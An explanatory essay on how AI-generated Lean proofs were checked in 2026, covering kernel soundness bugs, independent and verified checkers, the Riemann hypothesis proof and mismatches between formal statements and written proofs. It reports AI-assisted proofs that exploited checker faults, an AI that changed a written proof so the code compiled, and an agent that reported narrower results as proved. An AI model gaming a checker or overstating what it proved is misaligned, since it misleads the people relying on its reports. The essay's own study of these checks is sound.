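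Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code. He put it in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. His machine quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not make any claims about its work until he had seen the code compile, so it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code compiled. Buzzard then said in a comment published by Anthropic that the code proved the theorem "with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". He was right to insist on compiling it himself, but having to borrow a computer from the author makes a checker less independent.

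Question 3 arises because a theorem's meaning depends on both its text and the definitions Lean loaded before it. If an earlier file defined its own version of "prime" to mean any number above 1, the twin prime theorem would look the same on screen but be easy to prove.

To use a tool called Comparator, somebody writes a short "challenge" file that states the theorem, puts `sorry` in place of the proof and loads only Mathlib. Comparator then checks that the author has proved exactly this statement, with the same definitions, and has used only permitted axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends extra steps like these when an author might be trying to mislead. Fewer precautions are enough for an honest author, who may make mistakes but wants a valid proof.

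### The soundness bugs of summer 2026

Question 4 is about soundness bugs, faults that let a checker accept an invalid proof. A single one can be disastrous, because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose that a kernel accepts a proof of 0 = 1. Then for any number n,

n = n × 1 = n × 0 = 0,

so all numbers are equal, and every equation between numbers is "true".

The disproof that Lean accepted in July concerned the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, but it exploited a fault in the kernel.

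Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Kiran Gopinathan then reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released corrected versions. The kernel had failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition. De Moura called this a programming mistake rather than a flaw in Lean's logic. Someone writing Lean in the ordinary way would not have triggered it, because an earlier stage of the software rejects such definitions.

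A few days before the Collatz episode, Patrick Hulin had found a different soundness bug with the help of an OpenAI model, though the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) notes that it did not affect people who used Comparator in the recommended way. After the episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found more faults. Lean's developers fixed these too, and added tests and extra checks.

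Some of the bugs were outside the kernel's own code. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) lists fixes to Lean's memory management and an update to the library it uses for large-number arithmetic. Faults in either could have made the kernel give a wrong answer even if its own code had been correct.

### Why two checkers can both be wrong

As a second safeguard, Lean's users could check an exported proof with a kernel that somebody else had written. The main one was nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, Rust. But a week-old version of nanoda also accepted Kumar's disproof.

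According to de Moura, Kumar's file exploited unrelated bugs in the two programs, and users had found and fixed the nanoda bug the week before. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of that bug.

Independent checkers protect against accidental errors much better than against a deliberate search for an invalid proof that passes. Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one invalid proof in 1,000, independently of the other. An honest mistake then has a one in a million chance of passing both. But an author who can privately test a million invalid proofs, which AI makes much easier, should expect to find one that passes both and can publish only that one.

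Checkers can also fail together. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official one because its programmer, Mario Carneiro, had followed the official code closely in that part. Checkers written in Lean all depend on Lean's compiler. Different programmers can also make the same mistake separately, and one of the faults that Lean's developers fixed in August was also present in nanoda.

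Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubted that outside checkers were worth the trouble. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He preferred a design from the 1970s in which only the kernel's rules can create a theorem, so the software does not need to store the whole proof. He pointed out that people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, the system he helped to create, and he did not claim that this design makes a system immune to them.

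Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the kernel faults that Selsam had found up to then. The test cases came from a deliberate search for bugs, and nobody had relied on them as proofs, but they show that a second checker can catch what the first one misses. If somebody finds a bug later, storing the proofs also lets others run the corrected checkers on the old exports and see whether any accepted proof depended on the bug.

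### How worried should mathematicians be?

De Millo and Lipton, who had argued in 1979 that proofs need a social process, saw the bugs as a sign of a worse problem. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they borrow an argument from the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that reading a program's code is not enough to trust it, because the tools that turn the code into a working program could be corrupt. Someone who trusts a Lean proof also has to trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system. De Millo and Lipton fear a "Single Point of Collapse", in which a false result slips into a shared library among millions of lines that nobody reads, and everything built on it becomes worthless.

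They are right that one false theorem in a shared library would be enough to cause a collapse. But they also include the AI's reasoning among the things a reader must trust, and whether the kernel accepts a proof does not depend on how anyone found it. They attribute nanoda's failure to blind spots it shared with Lean, whereas de Moura traced the Collatz case to two unrelated faults. A collapse also need not be permanent, since people can recheck the library whenever the checkers improve.

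The danger also depends on whether AI systems look for bugs when asked for proofs. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody explicitly asked it to, only publicity stunts made to look that way. Breitner works at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, so he would probably have heard of any known case. But an attempt could have gone unnoticed, and he still thought that "something had to be done".

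### Checkers with their own proofs

Breitner wanted a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Carneiro had been working towards one for years with lean4lean, but the proof was not ready. So on 30 July Breitner began a different approach with Claude. He modified nanoda to justify each step in set theory as it ran. This worked on a large part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical. Under his supervision, Claude then wrote con-leche, a checker in Lean, along with its proof. The proof covers the whole program, so con-leche does not have to justify every step each time it runs.

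The main idea of the proof is fairly simple. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a member of that type, much as 3 is a member of the natural numbers. We can translate types into sets. Write [S] for the set that corresponds to a statement S, and [p] for the object that corresponds to a proof p. Breitner's aim was to show that whenever the checker accepts p as a proof of S,

[p] ∈ [S].

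A false statement such as 0 = 1 corresponds to the empty set, which has no members. So the checker can't accept a proof of it.

de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains what this guarantee assumes. The set theory used in the translation has to be consistent. By a theorem of Gödel, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so some assumption like this is unavoidable. The official kernel also has to have checked con-leche's own proof correctly. This looks circular, because people use con-leche to guard against faults in the official kernel. But a fault in the official kernel would matter here only if con-leche's proof happened to depend on it.

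The third assumption is that Lean's compiler turned con-leche's code into a program that does what the code describes. Thompson raised the same worry. Breitner responded by having an AI translate con-leche into Rust and then proving that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same method. Rust has its own compiler, so compiler errors would mislead a user who runs both programs only if two unrelated compilers hid the same invalid proof. This makes a failure much less likely, though it does not end the regress.

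Since October 2026, Lean has come with the proof checkers con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and one command runs them all. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The Lean Kernel Arena, a site that compares checkers on the same tests, includes checkers written in several languages. One is written in assembly language, which gives a processor its instructions almost directly.

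### The Riemann hypothesis, checked in a day

Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 with a four-page note but no paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), so referees had no written argument to read. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, called modules.

Other people had settled what the proof had to show more than a year before Alpöge's announcement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), a refereed paper, describes Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The statement lists the well-understood zeros (−2, −4, −6 and so on) and requires every other zero to have real part 1/2. It also excludes the number 1. The zeta function has no value there, but Mathlib assigns one because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere.

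Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all the modules without errors on the day of the announcement. The main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. He also confirmed that his copies of 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte, which ruled out the possibility that someone had quietly changed a definition. He then exported the proof, which took up about 62 gigabytes, and ran several checkers. By 22:05 UTC that evening, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported these results:

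| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Official kernel, on each module | Accepted all 175,187 |
| Official kernel, on the export | Still running |
| nanoda, on the export | Accepted in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche, newest version, on the export | Accepted in about 3 minutes |
| con-leche and con-ron, versions supplied with Lean | Declined to give a verdict |
| lean4lean, on each module | Accepted all 175,187 |

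The older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because they did not support one kind of definition it uses, not because they had found a mistake. Lean4lean stopped checking five modules when it reached its limit on the number of steps, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. He reported these problems along with the successes, so readers could see which checks had finished.

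Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks on the university's computers. By 21 November he had compiled every module, listed the axioms, and run both the official kernel and nanoda without finding an error. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) includes the scripts and a log of the problems he met, so that anyone can repeat the work.

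That day Lean's users and developers certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers Buzzard's four questions in turn. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export. Comparator and a similar feature of con-leche had each confirmed that the code proved Mathlib's statement. Several checkers had accepted the export, including con-ron, which had declined it the day before.

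This was peer checking too, although nobody had to follow the argument or understand why the hypothesis is true. Different people wrote the statement, the checkers and the challenge file, and others compiled the code. Nobody had to examine all of it, which no referee could have done. The participants could also compare results more exactly than human readers can, because two people who obtain an identical export know that they are checking the same proof, while two referees who approve a paper may have skipped the same page.

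They were not completely independent of the author's company. Claude helped to find the proof and also wrote con-leche. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If every check had gone through Claude, a sceptic could reasonably have worried that they had all missed the same error. But Bailey had written nanoda separately, other people had contributed their own checkers, and anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the runs from the published files.

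Computer size limits who can check a large proof. Sutherland estimated that repeating his main check would take about 100 gigabytes of memory, which few mathematicians have on their own computers. De Moura has warned that the current way of exporting proofs can't handle the largest projects, one of which already has more than 50 million lines. If proofs keep growing, fewer people will be able to check them, and more of those people will work for the companies that produce the proofs.

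Authors can also make their proofs smaller. On 25 November a version of the Riemann proof appeared with only about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, and Rubinstein confirmed it as well. This version is about a thirtieth the size of Mathlib, which should let many more people check it on their own machines.

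## Can the computer-checked proof differ from the published claim?

When Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib already had a formal statement of it that experts had examined. Most new theorems have no such statement. Their proofs can pass every check in Lean and still not support the published claim, because the formal statement may differ from the theorem people care about. Even if the statement is right, the formal proof may use a different argument from the written one, so errors in the written proof can remain.

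### Statements that are false or too easy

Buzzard gives an example on Xena of how a statement can go wrong. With different names for the variables, it looks like this:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 3 ≤ k → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

The Lean statement that no natural numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n > 2 is false, even though it looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement, because a statement can be well formed without being true. The version that Anthropic's agents proved requires x, y and z to be greater than 0, and according to Asher, the repository's checks confirm that it matches Mathlib's statement of the theorem.

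Nobody could prove the false version, so the mistake would come out once somebody tried. A statement that is too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. Suppose that someone stating the twin prime conjecture types an arrow, which means "implies", where there should be an "and":

```
theorem twin_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, n < p → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2) :=
  ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩
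```

The theorem now requires only a number p such that, if p is greater than n, then p and p + 2 are prime. The proof uses p = 0. Since 0 is never greater than n, the condition is never met and the statement is automatically true. The proof is valid and contains no `sorry`, but it proves nothing about twin primes.

Code can also prove a worthwhile result other than the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Buzzard reports that 290 of the results came with Lean code, and that in about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard points out that OpenAI never claimed the code proved the conjecture, but a reader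 who saw the code next to the paper could easily assume it did.

Checking a statement can take a lot of reading. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that Axiom stated it correctly is that its agents proved it. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a definition loose enough to let in groups that don't belong would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof wouldn't reveal the mistake.

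### A constant in the Kepler conjecture

The Flyspeck project shows how much can depend on the order of a few words. Take a packing of balls of radius 1, and let N(r) be the number of balls whose centres lie within distance r of a fixed point. The formal theorem is that every packing has a constant c such that, for all r ≥ 1,

N(r) ≤ πr³/√18 + cr².

A container of radius r has r³ times the volume of one ball. Dividing by r³ therefore shows that the balls fill at most about π/√18 + c/r of the container. As r grows, c/r shrinks to 0, which leaves the Kepler conjecture's bound of π/√18.

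In this version, each packing can have its own c. Scharf (2017), in *On a Detail in Hales's "Dense Sphere Packings"*, explained that statements about finite packings need one c that works for all of them. Otherwise the theorem doesn't limit how densely, say, 1,000 balls can be packed. N(r) is never more than 1,000, so if we choose c = 1,000, the inequality holds however the balls are packed. Scharf worked through the written proof and calculated a constant that does not depend on the packing. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, gives 24,373 as one such constant, from an informal calculation that the formal proof does not cover.

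The formal theorem does imply the Kepler conjecture, which is about infinite packings, and the project's members wrote in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) that a uniform constant exists but that they "only formalize the weaker statement". Kallel and El Louadi (2026) are therefore too harsh when they call this, in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, the clearest documented case of a formal statement that binds a variable in the wrong place. Still, a reader who missed the difference could quote the theorem for finite packings and be wrong about what the computer had checked.

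### Why no program can settle the match

A program can't directly confirm that a formal statement S matches an informal question Q, because it can only compare S with another formal statement. So somebody has to write a formal version of Q, called S′. The program might then prove that S and S′ are equivalent, but we would still need to know whether S′ matches Q, which is the same problem. Kallel and El Louadi call this the "grounding regress", and argue that it can end only when a person judges that a formal statement has the intended meaning. They took the idea from James Fetzer, who argued in 1988 that a formal proof about a computer program can't establish how a physical machine will behave.

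Programs can still help check that a formal statement S matches the published claim. If two teams independently formalize the claim as S and S′, and Lean verifies a proof that the two are equivalent, then S can be wrong only if both teams misread the claim in the same way. If S′ comes from Mathlib, experts have already reviewed it.

An AI system can also compare the formal and informal versions and give an opinion on whether they match. The regress argument shows that this opinion would be a judgement rather than a proof, but not that only people can judge well. Somebody has to find out how often the AI is right, and one early attempt to use AI this way went badly. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in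 one book, but a Lean user quoted by Bastounis and colleagues looked at it and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error.

*AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) describes a later Meta benchmark of 341 tasks in which an AI has to prove a theorem in Lean and build any definitions and lemmas it needs. Mathematicians with Lean experience wrote and audited the formal statement for every task.

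### What people had to read in OpenAI's ten results

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August 2026, announced results on ten long-standing open problems, each with a formal proof. Kallel, a consultant, and El Louadi, an academic at a management school in Tunis, measured the files. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes, 379 times as much as the statements, which took up 55.6 kilobytes across 12 separate files. The length of AI-written proofs therefore does not stop people from reviewing the statements.

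The definitions are a bigger obstacle, because a reader has to compare each of a theorem's local definitions with the usual meaning before relying on the theorem. The 12 files contain 218 definitions of their own, which support 38 theorem statements. The file about spherical codes has 60, and the one about the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, has 40, including its own versions of a Turing machine and of the complexity class NP. Two other files have only three each. Kallel and El Louadi criticise the files for not using Mathlib's definitions, but they don't report how many of the 218 notions Mathlib had defined, and OpenAI had to supply a definition where Mathlib had none.

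The repository's records listed the review status as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that AI agents rather than people had reviewed the statements. A blog post about the same release by the company noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), independently reports this status, the 12 main results and the separate statement files. It does not count bytes or definitions, so those figures come only from Kallel and El Louadi, though anyone can recount them from the public files.

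Before proof assistants, checking the statement was partly a by-product of checking the proof. A referee who works through an argument has to understand the objects in it, and will often notice if the theorem is misstated. Once a computer takes over the proof, somebody has to check the statement as a separate job. Kallel and El Louadi list six kinds of mismatch to look for:

| Kind of mismatch | What a reader has to check | Example |
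|---|---|---|
| Order of quantifiers | Whether a quantity depends on something it shouldn't | Flyspeck's constant c |
| Reformulation | Whether the formal claim implies the original one | Flyspeck counts balls in a container instead of defining density as a limit |
| Local definition | Whether it agrees with the standard definition | OpenAI's 218 definitions |
| Restricted range | Whether the statement covers every intended object | A definition that considers only objects at one of Lean's size levels |
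| Condition met only formally | Whether the object meets the condition in the intended sense | The disputed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture |
| Encoding | Whether a formal model of computation is a fair one | OpenAI's own Turing machines |

The categories overlap, and Kallel and El Louadi have not yet tried them on a large collection. "Condition met only formally" is also hard to treat as a separate category. If Lean accepts a proof that an object meets a condition, the object meets the condition as the code defines it. Any remaining doubt must be about the definitions, which the other categories already cover.

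### When the formal proof is not the written proof

A correct formal statement protects the theorem but not the text that comes with it. Bastounis and colleagues showed this with a simple claim about the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1,

namely that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof, which factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that both factors are nonnegative. But multiplying this out gives x³ + x² − x − 1, which is a different polynomial. The factor x − 1 is also negative when x is less than 1. At x = 0 the wrong factorisation gives −1, while p(0) = 1.

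They gave this argument to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked for it as a Lean proof that compiles. The AI worked out the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and returned a valid proof. Such a proof can be as short as this:

```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x + 1) * (x - 1)^2 := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (by linarith) (sq_nonneg (x - 1))
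```

The command `ring` checks that the two sides of the factorisation agree. If we use the wrong factorisation instead, `ring` fails and Lean rejects the proof at that step, so a faithful translation would have exposed the error. But the user had asked for code that compiles, and the AI could produce it only by departing from the text. Somebody who heard only that Lean had accepted the result would probably conclude that the written proof was right.

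An AI may also replace a correct argument with a different one. In another test, the written proof showed that the square of a symmetric matrix has a nonnegative trace (the sum of its diagonal entries). It first changed coordinates so that the entries off the diagonal became 0. The AI skipped this step, which is unnecessary. For example, if the matrix has rows (a, b) and (b, d), the trace of its square is a² + 2b² + d², which is nonnegative in any coordinates.

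Even before AI, people sometimes changed a proof when they formalised it. Hales divides those who formalise proofs into "scribes", who copy the original faithfully, and "revisionists", who try to improve it, and he counts himself a revisionist. His 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture divided space into complicated pieces. The formal proof uses a different division, which Christian Marchal introduced in 2007, so it does not check the 1998 text. But Hales published the new argument as a book, and its lemmas carry seven-letter codes that also appear in the formal proof, so readers can find the formal version of each one.

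### Four derivatives or five?

In 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. It published a written proof and Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two in a couple of places and found they did not match.

One mismatch is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns the equation Nφ = F on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface. Here F is a known function, φ is the unknown function and N is a derivative in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds the first m derivatives of φ using derivatives of F. The bound requires m + 4 derivatives of F in the written proof, but m + 5 in the Lean code.

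To see where these numbers come from, think of F as a sum of waves with different frequencies. If we can bound s derivatives of F, then its waves of frequency q have size at most about 1/qˢ. Solving the equation can enlarge each of them by a factor of about q, and taking m derivatives by a further qᵐ. The number of waves with frequency close to q is also proportional to q. Together they contribute at most about

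q × q × qᵐ × 1/qˢ = 1/q^(s − m − 2).

With s = m + 4 this is 1/q², and the sum 1/1² + 1/2² + 1/3² + … is finite, so four extra derivatives are enough. Five would give terms of 1/q³, whose sum is also finite, but three would give terms of 1/q, whose sum is infinite.

The written lemma looks right, but Lean has checked only a weaker version. The other mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean code proves a different inequality by a different argument, without using a theorem that the written proof cites from the literature. When asked, GPT-6 Astra pointed out each of these mismatches in just over three minutes. Bastounis and colleagues describe confirming them by hand as delicate and very time-consuming, and warn that there may be more.

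They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Even if it contained errors, the theorem would still be proved, because its formal proof is complete. But a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 with four extra derivatives can rely only on the written proof, which needs refereeing as much as any other.

### How hard is faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also proved that, in one sense, no AI can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. They imagine a textbook that takes a polynomial equation in n and several other unknowns, and defines n₀ as the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. The book then sets r = 1/(n₀ + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if n₀ exists. A faithful translator would have to determine whether n₀ exists, and refuse to translate if it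 doesn't.

The equation x + y − n = 0 has the solution x = n, y = 0 for every n, so n₀ does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation then gives n₀ = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the algebra even though the original remark referred to a number that does not exist.

No program can decide in general whether a polynomial equation has a solution in natural numbers. Deciding whether n₀ exists is harder. No program can always do it when there are nine or more other unknowns, even with a device that could determine whether any given program will ever stop. Bastounis and colleagues can make the problem harder without limit by making the definition of n₀ more complicated.

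This result assumes a translator that must give a correct answer for every equation in an infinite, artificial family. A real translator could report that it has no answer, or ask the author. It could also state the assumption "suppose that n₀ exists" and leave readers to judge whether it holds. Mathematicians don't usually define a number without some reason to think that it exists, and a referee can ask for the reason. Similarly, no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, but programmers can still prove that a particular program does.

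The difficulty in the Navier–Stokes mismatches was that the AI had taken a different route, not whether some number existed, so the theorem does not explain them either. Meta's textbooks and the polynomial test are better reasons for caution.

### Making mismatches easier to catch

Authors can make a statement easier to review by using Mathlib's definitions wherever they exist and putting the statement in a short separate file, as OpenAI did in August. If Mathlib lacks a definition, they can propose one for the library, where experts will review it and other people will use it.

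They can also prove sanity-check lemmas, simple facts that any correct definition must satisfy. Someone who writes their own definition of "prime" could prove that 2 and 3 are prime and 4 is not, or better, that the definition is equivalent to Mathlib's. Someone who defines the smallest of the 26 exceptional simple groups could prove that it has 7,920 elements. A definition that fails such a test is wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong, since two different simple groups can have the same number of elements. Authors should also give an example that meets all of a theorem's assumptions, because a theorem whose assumptions contradict each other is true but empty. Before starting a long proof, they could ask an AI to look for a very short proof or disproof of the statement. This would probably catch both the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem and the empty theorem about twin primes.

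Somebody still has to check that each formal statement matches the published claim. Kallel and El Louadi want journals to require a named specialist to certify this and to record who did it. They also want authors to list their local definitions. Naming the reviewer puts someone's reputation at stake, which the label "agent-reviewed" does not. It is hard to find people who know both Lean and, say, the theory of von Neumann algebras, and who will spend days on someone else's theorem. Kallel and El Louadi expect this shortage to last for years, though they accept that more mathematicians are learning to read formal code.

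Software that checks a written proof has to follow the proof's steps instead of looking for any route to the conclusion. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits each proof into small steps and counts a Lean proof as evidence only if an AI judges that the Lean statement matches the step. On 350 olympiad-style problems, the system correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.3% when the same model judged the proofs directly. On 200 university-level problems the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%, so the system was still wrong on about one proof in six across the two sets.

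Wang (2026), in *KAPPA*, describes AI agents that compare each formal statement with the paper before trying to prove it, and record a fingerprint of the statement so that later changes can be detected. If the proof depends on an unproved result, the agents list that result as an assumption. Wang tested the software on three published statistics papers, using the versions that preceded their public corrections. It found the known error in all three, but three papers are too few to show how often it would miss an error. When Wang gave the same papers to the same AI model with Lean but without this procedure, the model reported some results as proved when it had proved only narrower versions.

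## How have mathematicians checked proofs released by AI companies?

OpenAI released AI-generated mathematics several times between October 2025 and October 2026, and outsiders did much of the checking. How long they took depended largely on how much they had to read and whether experts had seen the work before the announcement.

### Ten problems that were not open

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of them online. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that "GPT-5 found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and had made progress on 11 others. But the model had found solutions that other people had already published, as *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) recounts. Weil took the post down.

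Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. A proof assistant could not have caught this mistake, because a proof published decades ago is still valid. Finding a forgotten solution is still useful, since it saves other people from working on a solved problem.

### First Proof

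In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems. The first round, in February 2026, used ten problems that their authors had already solved. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten and posted its attempts on 14 February. It initially thought its proof for problem 2 was probably right. Six days later, after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it now believed this proof was wrong. It still thought five of the other proofs had a high chance of being correct.

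OpenAI's staff picked the best of several attempts at some problems, and sometimes asked the model to expand a proof after an expert commented on it, so the results don't show what the model could do alone.

In June the organisers ran the second round themselves, testing OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three systems built by academic groups. They paid experts to spend two days at Harvard grading up to 40 answers. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best system solved six or seven of the ten problems. The graders accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, and some answers were borderline.

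Reviewing one ordinary proof often takes half a year or more, so paying experts and putting them in one place made the process much faster. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, still called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task". She also told Nature that several solutions had copied phrases from an earlier paper without citing it.

### A counterexample that arrived with its referees

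In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n pairs, because each point away from the edge has four neighbours and each pair uses two points. A grid with spacing 1/5 gives about 6n pairs when n is large, because most points have 12 others at distance 1, either 5 steps away in one direction or 3 steps in one direction and 4 in the other. With more points, finer grids can do better still, but the number of pairs in these grids grows only slightly faster than n.

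Mathematicians expected that, for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs in any arrangement would stay below n raised to that exponent once n was large enough. An OpenAI model found an infinite family of arrangements that break this bound for some fixed exponent above 1.

OpenAI (2026) announced the result on 20 May. On the same day, nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, released a "digested, human-verified version" of the proof. They had reworked it until people could follow and explain it. They also simplified the argument, generalised it a little and traced its crucial ideas to earlier mathematicians.

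Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given several mathematicians early access, which helps explain this speed. They had checked the proof before the public heard the claim.

Other researchers soon built on the result. By August, Bloom, Will Sawin and two colleagues had written a paper disproving the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, and OpenAI lists that paper among the research that followed. A formal proof of the original result came after the human check. Buzzard recounts in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced it on 26 June, after guiding ChatGPT through the work.

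Another counterexample that summer needed much less preparation. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about functions built from polynomials that move points in space. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a function stretches volume near each point. The conjecture said that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the function can be reversed. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a function in three dimensions, found with Claude, whose determinant is −2 everywhere. It sends several points to the same place, so it can't be reversed.

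Mathematicians can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by calculating a determinant and evaluating the function at a few points. The whole function fits in one social media post (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*). Alpöge announced the counterexample on a Sunday afternoon, and people had verified it by the time Buzzard woke up in London the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*).

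### What became of the ten results of August

The proofs that OpenAI released on 1 August 2026 were much longer. OpenAI estimated that finding all ten would cost about $2,000 in computing at its usual prices. Staff prepared the manuscripts with help from the same model, which then wrote the formal proofs, and the company took responsibility for their correctness.

Some of the best evidence about these results comes from specialists who used them. One of the ten proofs constructs a "non-sofic" group, which simpler groups cannot approximate in a certain way. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, soon used the proof's criterion to find a different source of examples. Kun and Thom then examined how the argument works and produced more examples. People can't easily adapt an argument without understanding it, so these papers are good evidence that its central idea works.

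Another result concerns the closest vector problem, the problem of finding the point of a grid-like lattice nearest to a given target. OpenAI proved that it is hard even to find a lattice point whose distance from the target is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the smallest possible, where n is the number of dimensions. Song then proved that it is hard to get within a factor of nearly n^(1/8). In 256 dimensions, these factors are about 1.014 and 2. A fast method for getting within a factor of 1.014 would also get within a factor of 2, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's if both use the same definitions and assumptions. OpenAI's theorem would then be true even if OpenAI's proof contained an error.

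Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) collected 18 reports on the ten results and describe them, along with these follow-up papers, in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*. None of the reports describes a confirmed serious error in a main result. However, they organised the reviews and wrote some of the material themselves. The 18 reports did not come from 18 independent reviewers, and three of the results got only one report each.

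The reviewers had the most doubts about the proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which gives the largest possible volume for certain convex shapes. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, and the other asked for major ones because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to check. Neither found a false step, but readers need to do more work before the proof is fully checked.

Sienicki and Sienicki had to withdraw one objection. A proof about quantum games uses a condition on the average probability of losing, given some earlier wins. The manuscript writes this as

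average of P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) > δ,

where the bar over W means "not". An early audit relied on text that software had extracted from the PDF, and the software had dropped the bar. The condition then seemed to concern the probability of winning. If each game has a 90% chance of being won and δ is 0.2, the real condition fails, since 0.1 is less than 0.2, but the altered one holds. The objection made sense for the altered formula, and Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew it once they had looked at the typeset page. Anyone who gives an AI system text extracted from a PDF runs the same risk.

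### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

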